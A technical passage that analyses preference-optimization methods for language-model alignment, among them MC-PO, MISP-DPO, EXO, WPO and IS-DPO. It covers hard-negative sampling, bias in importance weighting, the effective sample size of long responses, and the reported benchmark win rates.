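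The correction removes DPO's weighting of hard pairs, but the kernel still picks hard negatives more often. The correction also makes it essential to keep the chosen response in the draw. If the draw leaves that response out, the update becomes Bengio and Sénécal's self-normalized estimate, which in our example drives C's probability towards one with three candidates or fewer. Experiments by Olmin and colleagues, who trained models of tabular data with 20 samples per example, suggest that this matters in practice. On one dataset, the average test log-likelihood was −607 when the estimate left out the data point and −15 when the estimate included it. On the two datasets with the most variables, training without the data point was too unstable to report.

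One simpler remedy is to use all the candidates in the softmax loss. This involves no sampling and so needs no correction, but it requires a gradient through every response. Another is to halve β. In the example, β = 0.5 with the uncorrected loss gives exactly P, provided that the chosen response stays in the draw or there are very many candidates. A developer who tunes β by experiment may therefore compensate for the shift without knowing about it.

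### When the gradient is unbiased

Following results by Olmin and colleagues, the Amazon team gives two conditions under which the estimate of the gradient of log Z_θ is unbiased. The first is that y₀ comes from p_θ. Such estimates are normally biased because they divide by an estimated sum. But when a set of responses includes one draw from p_θ, sets with a large estimated sum become more likely, in exact proportion to that sum, which cancels the effect of the division.

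In preference data, y₀ is a response that someone preferred rather than a sample from p_θ. If the chosen responses came from p_θ, the upward and downward parts of the gradient would cancel on average, and training would not change the model. The model learns only because the chosen responses differ from its own, and that difference makes the estimate biased. The bias fades if training brings p_θ close to the distribution of chosen responses, which is how Olmin and colleagues use the result.

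The preprint of *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* bases an online version, OnMC-PO, on this condition. OnMC-PO samples several responses from the current model and uses the best one as y₀. But the best of several responses does not follow the model's distribution. In our example, suppose the model matches P and the judge always ranks C first. The condition requires y₀ to be C 30% of the time, but the best of six responses is C 88% of the time. One could meet the condition and still learn by keeping the preferred response as the positive and estimating Z_θ from a separate set that includes an ordinary draw from p_θ, but the loss would then no longer be DPO's.

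The second condition is that μ equals p_θ. Olmin and colleagues show that the gradient of the ranking loss is then the exact likelihood gradient times M/(M + 1). This agrees with Blanc and Rendle's theorem that only the model's own distribution gives unbiased sampling. In MC-PO, however, p_θ is μ multiplied by exp(r̂), so the two are equal only if all the implicit rewards are equal. This holds at the start of training, when the kernel's choice is uniformly random.

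### Win rates against DPO

The Amazon team trained two supervised fine-tuned models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on Nectar, a dataset with seven ranked responses per prompt from different language models. The top-ranked response was the chosen one. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which already had extensive instruction training, on its own responses to UltraFeedback prompts. The model generated six responses per prompt, and a larger Llama model picked the best.

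The table gives win rates against GPT-4, averaged over three runs, on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, another set of open-ended prompts. Another language model judged the responses. CPO is a loss that doesn't use a reference model.

| Method | Mistral, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral, Arena-Hard | Llama, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama, Arena-Hard | Llama Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama Instruct, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
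| DPO, random rejected response | 25.1 | 42.0 | 33.7 | 60.3 | 64.2 | 75.9 |
| CPO | 24.3 | 49.7 | 29.1 | 55.3 | 65.3 | 77.9 |
| MC-PO | 30.9 | 52.8 | 35.8 | 63.8 | 66.9 | 76.7 |
| OnMC-PO | 30.5 | 52.9 | 39.7 | 64.2 | 72.6 | 77.7 |

MC-PO beat DPO in all six columns. Its largest leads, 5.8 and 10.7 points on Mistral, are the least certain because DPO's results there had standard deviations of 6.8 and 11.9 points between runs. On Llama, the leads were 2.1 and 3.5 points, with much less variation. MC-PO's standard deviation never exceeded 2 points, so its results were at least more repeatable.

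The team considers the gains on Llama Instruct smaller and suggests this is because six responses from one model offer too little variety. The Arena-Hard results fit the claim of smaller gains, since MC-PO led DPO by only 0.8 points and trailed CPO. On AlpacaEval 2, however, it led DPO by 2.7 points, slightly more than with the other Llama model.

OnMC-PO raised Llama Instruct's AlpacaEval 2 score by another 5.7 points, to 72.6. This gain seems to come from fresh responses rather than the kernel, because online DPO with random rejected responses also scored 72.6. On Arena-Hard, OnMC-PO scored 77.7 and online DPO scored 73.3. Part of that gap reflects an unexplained drop in the baseline, since online DPO scored lower than ordinary DPO, which scored 75.9.

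Using more negatives also helped MC-PO. With three negatives instead of one, Llama's scores rose from 35.8 to 37.4 on AlpacaEval 2 and from 63.8 to 66.2 on Arena-Hard. When the negatives were random, the same change raised each score by less than a point. Pairing the chosen response with each rejected one quadrupled the training time, and DPO still scored only 34.2 and 59.6.

It is unclear how strongly the kernel favours hard negatives in these runs. With β = 0.01, a response's weight doubles only when its log-probability rises by 69 relative to the reference model. The log-probability of a long response can change by that much during training, but early on the choice must be close to uniformly random.

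### Larger gradients and good answers in the rejected pile

The main argument for hard negatives is that DPO's gradient is small for pairs the model already ranks correctly. Olmin and colleagues found a related benefit in a toy problem, fitting a five-dimensional Gaussian with the ranking objective. Training converged faster with negatives from the current model, or from a sampler trained to imitate it, than with negatives from the true data distribution.

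Comparing MC-PO with two variants partly supports the argument. Always picking the rejected response with the lowest weight gave poor and unstable results. Always picking the one with the highest weight matched MC-PO when there were five good candidates, but the team found that random draws from the kernel worked best overall. *Aligning Multimodal Sequential Recommendations via Robust Direct Preference Optimization with Sparse MoE* reports a similar pattern in recommenders. Always rejecting the highest-scoring other item was only marginally better than rejecting a random one, while drawing at random from the top 50 worked best.

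A negative may be hard because it is a good answer. In Nectar, the second-ranked response may be nearly as good as the first, and if the model therefore gives it a high implicit reward, the kernel will select it as the rejected response more often. According to the preprint, the team removed the second-ranked responses for this reason, but MC-PO's scores fell when they went on to remove more of the high-ranked candidates. On this dataset, the benefit of strong candidates seems to have outweighed the harm of rejecting good ones.

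Near-copies of the chosen response can also harm training. The team made one for each prompt by swapping two tokens in the chosen response, then added it to the rejected candidates. When the copy was always used as the rejected response, Llama scored only 1.1 on AlpacaEval 2 and 3.2 on Arena-Hard. When DPO picked from the candidates at random, it scored 23.6 and 50.5, about 10 points lower than without the copies. MC-PO scored 29.0 and 58.1, a loss of 6 to 7 points. The team attributes the smaller loss to the kernel, which they say avoids such copies and favors responses that are hard because of their meaning. The formula doesn't clearly predict this, because swapping tokens makes a response unlikely under both the model and the reference model, and the implicit reward depends only on the ratio of their probabilities.

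Letting an external reward model choose the hard negatives is riskier in theory. If the chosen and rejected responses both come from P ∝ μ · exp(r), where r is the true reward, DPO learns no preference between responses. If the sampler weights r more heavily than this, the learned preferences reverse. MC-PO avoids this extreme because it uses the model's own implicit reward. When an answer's implicit reward falls, the kernel samples that answer less often, so the preference shrinks by half but keeps its direction.

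Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *HPS*, use an external reward model to pick one hard negative from about a hundred responses. They always take the top-ranked response as the chosen one, so a pair can't also occur with its preference flipped. On HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, their method raised the average gap in log ratios between chosen and rejected responses from 0.35 under DPO to 2.72. A separate reward model scored the two methods' responses almost equally (0.430 and 0.431), but a language model acting as judge preferred their method's responses in 59% of comparisons and DPO's in 14%.

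Without a correction, favoring hard negatives changes the target. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) proves that if the chosen responses come from the reference model, only one distribution of rejected responses makes DPO converge to a given target. For MC-PO, the shift has the same effect as doubling β, so it does not change the order of the implicit rewards. With β = 0.01 and two passes over the data, the runs above probably stopped far from any optimum, so the extra gradient from hard negatives likely affected their win rates more than the shift did.

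## Importance weights for rejected responses: MISP-DPO and related methods

MC-PO favours hard negatives and does not correct for how this changes the target. Importance weighting seems to avoid this problem by letting developers pick the most informative negatives, then weight each one to cancel the effect of picking it more often. Several alignment methods use weights that look like this, but some of those weights serve a different purpose.

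### Choosing wrong images in MISP-DPO

Models that answer questions about images often describe things that are not in the picture. An earlier method, mDPO, keeps the prompt and the correct answer fixed and trains the model to assign that answer a higher probability with the right image than with an altered one. *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends this with MISP-DPO, which uses several wrong images as the negatives.

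Let r̂(m) be β · log[π_θ(y | x, m)/π_ref(y | x, m)], the implicit reward of the correct answer y when image m accompanies prompt x. For the right image m⁺ and wrong images m₁, …, m_N, the image loss is

loss = −log [ exp(r̂(m⁺)) / (exp(r̂(m⁺)) + Σᵢ exp(r̂(mᵢ))) ]

This is the Softmax-DPO loss with images in place of items. Li and colleagues add an ordinary DPO loss on a pair of text answers and give the two losses equal weight.

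In DPO, log Z cancels because both responses answer the same prompt. Here the image is part of the prompt, so each image has its own Z and the terms need not cancel. It is therefore safer to read the loss as training a classifier to pick out the right image. If the model is flexible enough, r̂(m) converges, up to a constant, to the log of the ratio of how often m is the right image to how often it is a wrong one.

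The wrong images come from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. The selection has three steps:

1. CLIP, a model that represents images and text as vectors in a shared space, encodes the prompt and every candidate image. Li and colleagues combine the two vectors for each image and subtract the result from that of the right image.
2. A sparse autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few active features and then reconstructs it, processes each difference. A candidate scores highly if its difference is hard to reconstruct or activates the features strongly.
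3. The algorithm picks the candidate with the highest score, then keeps adding candidates, with a bonus for being unlike those it has already picked.

### Do the weights correct for the selection?

Li and colleagues' gradient formula weights each wrong image by exp(aᵢ)/q(mᵢ), where aᵢ = r̂(mᵢ) − r̂(m⁺) and q is the probability that the sampler proposes the image. This weight resembles Bengio and Sénécal's, but the formula doesn't divide it by the sum of the weights. At the start of training, every aᵢ is zero, and the loss above pushes down each of three wrong images with a weight of β/4. If q is uniform over 10,000 candidates, the formula gives 7,500β instead. A consistent version would subtract log q from the score of every image, including the right one, as YouTube's retrieval model does for videos.

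A bigger problem is that the selection algorithm is deterministic. It picks the same three images every time, so each of them has a selection probability of one and every other image has a probability of zero. Dividing by one changes nothing, and no weight can account for images the algorithm never picks. MISP-DPO's procedure therefore selects useful negatives but does not correct for the sampling distribution.

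A working correction would also cancel much of the selection's intended effect. If hard images appeared ten times as often but each counted a tenth as much, the target would be the same as without selection, and the only possible gain would be less noise.

### Results with selected and random images

Li and colleagues trained three models on about 5,000 examples. The table shows the share of answers with hallucinations on MMHal-Bench (lower is better) and accuracy on HallusionBench (higher is better), both in percent.

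| Training | LLaVA 7B, MMHal | Hallusion | Qwen 7B, MMHal | Hallusion | Qwen 3B, MMHal | Hallusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0 | 47.7 | 18.1 | 70.5 | 22.3 | 64.7 |
| DPO, text pairs only | 37.5 | 55.6 | 11.5 | 69.9 | 18.8 | 65.2 |
| Three random images | 36.5 | 55.9 | 16.7 | 70.2 | 16.7 | 65.0 |
| MISP-DPO | 32.3 | 57.5 | 11.5 | 71.2 | 13.5 | 65.5 |

Selected images beat random ones in every column, but MMHal-Bench has only 96 questions, so the gaps there are three to five answers. The headline 30% improvement for LLaVA over the untrained model is an average of the relative changes in nine scores, and more than a third of it comes from one HallusionBench score that rose from 12.3 to 24.8.

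Compared with random images, picking the wrong images most similar to the right one lowered the hallucination rate for the larger Qwen model, to 12.5%, but raised it for the smaller one, to 19.8%. Performance peaked at three wrong images, and using five lowered the HallusionBench score. None of the reported comparisons tests the division by q separately from how the images are selected.

### EXO: weights for a different KL divergence

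Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024) use importance weights to solve a different problem in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*. As the background section showed, maximizing reward with a KL penalty is the same as minimizing KL(π_θ ‖ π*). This divergence is an average over the trained model's own responses. Their method, EXO, estimates it from K responses that the reference model wrote, so each response needs a weight proportional to π_θ/π_ref. With a coefficient of 1 in the implicit reward, the self-normalized weight is

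vᵢ = exp(r̂(yᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(r̂(yⱼ))

Let wᵢ be the share that the true rewards assign to the same response, as in InfoNCA. The two losses, up to a constant, are

EXO loss = Σᵢ vᵢ · log(vᵢ/wᵢ)

InfoNCA loss = Σᵢ wᵢ · log(wᵢ/vᵢ)

The EXO loss is zero when v and w agree for every set of responses, so it has the same optimum as InfoNCA, π*, for any K of at least 2. Ji and colleagues also prove that EXO's gradient matches the reinforcement learning gradient, but only as K goes to infinity.

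The losses can differ when the model can't represent the target π*. Minimizing KL(π* ‖ π_θ), as InfoNCA does with many responses, heavily penalizes giving little probability to responses the target often produces, so the model spreads out to cover them all. Minimizing KL(π_θ ‖ π*) penalizes producing responses the target rarely produces, so the model concentrates on the target's main peaks.

In the three-answer example, suppose again that the model has to give A and C the same probability. With Q as the reference model and β = 1, the optima are:

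| Loss | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCA, two responses | 0.414 | 0.172 | 0.414 |
| EXO, two responses | 0.414 | 0.171 | 0.414 |
| InfoNCA, very many | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.400 |
| EXO, very many | 0.397 | 0.205 | 0.397 |

The number of responses matters more here than the direction of the divergence, though the direction would matter more if the target had several separate peaks and the model could represent only one.

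EXO also has a version for preference pairs, and its optimum is wrong even for a flexible model. It replaces w with a label of 1 − ε for the chosen response and ε for the rejected one, since a label of zero would make the loss infinite. DPO's loss is linear in the label, so conflicting judgments average out to the true win rate. EXO's loss is linear in the log of the label. If a beats b with probability p, the implicit rewards of a and b end up differing by

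(2p − 1) · log[(1 − ε)/ε]

when the correct difference is log[p/(1 − p)]. In our example with pairs from Q, ε = 0.1 happens to give about (0.51, 0.20, 0.29), close to the target, but ε = 0.01 gives (0.29, 0.09, 0.62). Scores from a reward model avoid this because they supply w directly.

EXO nevertheless did well in experiments. Ji and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarize posts and used GPT-4 to compare its summaries with the chosen ones in the dataset. With preference pairs, EXO won 55% of comparisons and DPO won 30.5%. With a reward model, EXO won 64%, the InfoNCA-style loss 41%, and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, 52%. They used the same β for EXO and DPO, which may not keep the two models equally close to the reference. But in a separate test on film reviews, they compared models at the same KL divergence from the reference, and EXO still earned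 higher rewards.

### WPO: weighting pairs by their current probability

Public preference datasets often contain responses that the model being trained would hardly ever write. *WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) multiplies each pair's DPO loss by π_θ(y⁺) · π_θ(y⁻) to make old pairs count as if the current model had generated them. No gradient passes through this weight.

WPO's weight is only the numerator of an importance weight. If the responses came from a distribution μ, each probability should be divided by μ(y). Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) point out in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that WPO's weight is correct only if μ is uniform. Suppose our model has reached P and the pairs come from Q. Correct importance weights would make C account for 30% of the weighted responses, but WPO's weights make it 7.7% because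 they don't correct for C's rarity under Q.

WPO's weight on a pair is the same whichever response wins, so it acts like a change in how often the pair is compared and doesn't move DPO's optimum for judged pairs. The weight cancels in the same way for constructed pairs, so it can't correct a wrong optimum there. WPO does change which errors a limited model or a short training run corrects first.

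Zhou and colleagues also tested weights based on only one of the two responses. Weighting by the rejected response alone worked about as well as the full method, while weighting by the chosen response alone usually did worse than plain DPO. They conclude that resembling the model's own responses matters more for rejected responses than for chosen ones.

Another possible explanation is that a one-sided weight changes the optimum, because it depends on which response won. In our example with β = 1 and the raw probability as the weight, weighting by the rejected response gives probabilities proportional to the square root of P, or (0.42, 0.26, 0.32). Weighting by the chosen response is self-reinforcing and drives A's probability towards one. The weights in the experiments were much milder, but they would shift the optimum in the same directions.

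Zhou and colleagues normalized those milder weights for length. The probability of a whole response is tiny and varies enormously, so they use the geometric mean of its token probabilities. They then divide each token's probability by the average probability of a token sampled at that point, so that the model's own responses get weights near one even when the model spreads its probability over many possible tokens.

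On AlpacaEval 2, with existing UltraFeedback pairs, WPO raised the length-adjusted win rate from DPO's 20.6% to 24.4% for a Mistral model and from 28.2% to 33.8% for Llama 3 8B. WPO without its adjustment for uncertainty reached 22.0% for Mistral. Ackermann and colleagues found less benefit, as WPO beat DPO in only three of their six comparisons.

### The full ratio

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) supply the missing denominators in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*. Their method, IS-DPO, multiplies the DPO loss by

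[π_θ(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)] · [π_θ(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)]

For pairs sampled from the reference model, this weighting gives an unbiased estimate of the online DPO loss. If training treats the weight as fixed, the optimum for judged pairs is again π*. In practice, Nguyen and colleagues cap the weight. On a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, GPT-4 preferred IS-DPO's answers to the dataset's chosen answers 74.0% of the time, and DPO's 71.1% of the time.

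Ackermann and colleagues use the same ratio to retrain the reward model as the language model changes. But they raise the ratio to the power 0.001, which turns even a ratio of e⁵⁰ into 1.05, so the weights are nearly equal. Their method also replaces the reference model in the KL penalty. In a single-run comparison, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 68.6% with one retraining and 71.7% with two. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the new reference model.

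### Why the weights fail for long responses

A recommender weights one item at a time, whereas the weight of a response is a product of one ratio per token. *VESPO* (2026) notes that the variance of this product grows exponentially with the response's length.

Suppose each token's log ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the two models' probabilities for a token typically differ by about 10%. The log weight of a 400-token response then has a standard deviation of 0.1 · √400 = 2. If the log weights are normally distributed with variance v, the effective sample size is about exp(−v) times the number of draws.

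| Tokens in the response | Variance of the log weight | Effective share of the draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 100 | 1 | 37% |
| 400 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.005% |

With importance weighting, a thousand 400-token responses have an effective sample size of about 18. The loss is greater for pairs because a pair's weight is the product of its two responses' weights, so 10,000 pairs have an effective sample size of about three.

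The weights average exactly one over all the responses the sampler could write, but at 400 tokens the median weight is only 0.14. Rare responses with huge weights raise the average to one, and a finite dataset will usually miss them. This may explain why Nguyen and colleagues saw the average ratio fall during training. They describe the effect as a built-in form of early stopping, since most pairs gradually lose influence.

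### What each remedy brings back

**Clipping** caps the weight. In the 400-token case, a cap of e, about 2.7, raises the effective share from 1.8% to 29%. It also removes about half of the total weight, all from the responses that the current model favours most relative to the sampler. In the three-answer example, capping the weights P/Q at 1.5 makes C count for 18% of the responses instead of the correct 30%. Nguyen and colleagues got their best win rate on summaries, about 92%, with a cap of e, and both tighter and looser caps did worse.

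**Length normalization** takes the geometric mean of the token ratios. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) uses it to keep a few tokens from dominating the weight and to make similar caps suitable for responses of different lengths. In our 400-token case, the standard deviation of the log weight drops from 2 to 0.005. The weights are then almost equal, which removes the noise but also nearly all of the correction.

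**Per-token weights** multiply each token's gradient by that token's ratio alone. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) shows that the result is an unbiased gradient, but of a surrogate objective built around the model that wrote the samples. A token's weight doesn't depend on what follows it. Suppose that after a certain opening, the old model reached the right answer half the time and the current model does so 80% of the time. Full weights of 1.6 for the right answers and 0.4 for the wrong ones credit the opening with an 80% success rate. Per-token weights give the opening the same weight whether the answer is right or wrong, so they credit it with 50%. *Clip Your Sequences Fairly* (2025) makes the same argument about answers that share a beginning.

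*TIS-DPO* (2024) uses per-token weights for another purpose. It estimates how much each token contributes to the reward and gives useful tokens more weight. As in MISP-DPO, "importance" here means usefulness for training.

### Training on fresh samples

These weights all let old responses substitute for new ones, but a language model, unlike a recommender, can generate new ones. The new responses come from the model's own distribution, as Blanc and Rendle's theorem requires for an unbiased gradient.

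Policy-gradient methods, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models, rely on this. They maximize the average of R(y) = r(y) − β · log[π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)] over the model's own responses. The gradient is

Σ π_θ(y) · R(y) · ∇log π_θ(y)

The objective averages over π_θ, so a single response drawn from π_θ gives an unbiased estimate of its gradient, R(y) · ∇log π_θ(y), without any correction for sampling. The estimate doesn't require a partition function, and no response is labeled a negative in advance. To reduce noise, training subtracts a baseline from R, usually the average reward of other responses to the same prompt, and lowers the probability of responses that score below it.

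In the three-answer example, let the reward be log(P/Q), with β = 1 and the model starting at Q. The average pushes on the scores of A, B and C are −0.037, −0.085 and +0.122. The model writes C only one time in ten, which slows learning but doesn't change the distribution the model converges to. Once the model reaches P, R is the same for every answer and all the pushes are zero.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) connect this to preference losses in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*. They take K responses and subtract the average implicit reward of the other responses from each response's implicit reward. They do the same with the true rewards, then penalize the squared difference between the two results. On fresh samples, the gradient equals that of RLOO, a policy-gradient method whose baseline is the average reward of the other responses.

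### Reusing old samples

Generating long responses uses most of the compute in this kind of training, according to *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* (2026). Developers therefore often take several training steps on each batch, or keep generating while the model is being updated. The responses then come from an older model μ, so an unbiased gradient needs the weight π_θ/μ, and the problem with long responses returns.

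Sun and colleagues' result implies that old samples can be harmless when R includes a KL penalty. Even without weights, the gradient from these samples is then that of a squared loss, whose optimum is π* for any sampler that covers all the responses. Suppose instead that there is no penalty, the rewards of A, B and C are 1, 0 and 1.2, and all the samples come from Q. Subtracting the average reward of 0.72 from each reward and multiplying by how often that response appears gives pushes of +0.168, −0.216 and +0.048 on the three scores. A's score rises fastest, so its probability tends to one, even though C has the highest reward and fresh samples would lead to C.

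The newest methods adjust the weights according to how noisy they are. *TETPO* tempers the weights by raising each to a power below one, chosen to reach a target effective sample size. In the 400-token case, an effective share of 50% requires a power of about 0.42, which reduces a weight of 20 to 3.5 and moves the estimate back towards the old model's distribution. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes an alternative for text generation that applies the weights while the responses are being generated. Whenever the weights become too uneven, it copies partial responses with large weights, drops those with small ones and continues with equal weights.
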